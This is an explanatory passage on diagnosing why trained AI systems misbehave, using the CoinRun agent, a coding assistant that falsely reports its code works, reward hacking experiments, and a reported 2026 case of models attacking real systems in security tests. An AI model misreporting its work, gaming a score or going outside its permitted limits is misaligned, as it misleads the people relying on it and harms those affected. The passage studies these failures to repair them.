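Whether the CoinRun agent is malfunctioning depends on the standard. It fails to do what its developers intended, but it is very good at doing what it learned to do. A third standard, similar to the selected effects theory of biological function, is whether the agent does what training kept its weights for. This doesn't clearly settle the question, because moving right also led to the coin in every training level.

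Someone who has to repair the system will find it more useful to ask what would change the behaviour. The same unwanted act can have several causes. For example, a programming assistant might report that its code works when it does not.

| Cause | What a test would show | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability | It does well on easier problems, and no other aim explains its errors | Train it further on the task, or use a more capable system |
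| False belief | It corrects the report when it learns that the code fails | Give it better information |
| Learned trigger | It reports success after certain cues, even when the report gains it nothing | Train it on cases where the cue appears and the response is wrong |
| Learned goal that differs from the intended one | It reports success when this brings a high score, and finds another way to the score if the first stops working | Train it on cases where the intended goal and the score come apart, and stop rewarding the substitute |

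More ability helps in the first case but can make things worse in the last. For example, a better CoinRun player with the same learned goal would run past the coin faster. Preventing one kind of false report may do little if the system's goal is a high score, since it can look for another kind. The same correction might be enough if a trigger produces the false report.

The tests have to separate things that normally occur together, as experimenters did when they made rats ill from a food while the rats were away from the lever. Developers can move the coin, remove the grader, or set a task that the system cannot complete within the rules. They also need a comparison like the program that ran right at random, because a system can reach a target by accident. They should test several copies from separate training runs, because Golechha and colleagues' results varied widely between runs.

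The right fix also depends on whether the training objective would penalise the unwanted behaviour. The CoinRun agent's habit of going right would have lost it points if the coin's position had varied in training, so more varied levels were enough. In the reward hacking experiments, cheating earned full marks, so more tasks of the same kind would only have strengthened it. The developers had to change what earned marks or how the model understood the task.

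Anthropic has taken this approach since its models attacked real organisations' systems during security tests in 2026. It has been fixing or removing training environments that reward misbehaviour, and has expanded the training meant to give its models good values. Its checks before release had not shown how serious the problem was, so it has added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured security exercise with no permitted solution. A model that aims to do the task within its limits should stop and report that it can't be done, while one that aims for the score has a reason to go outside those limits.
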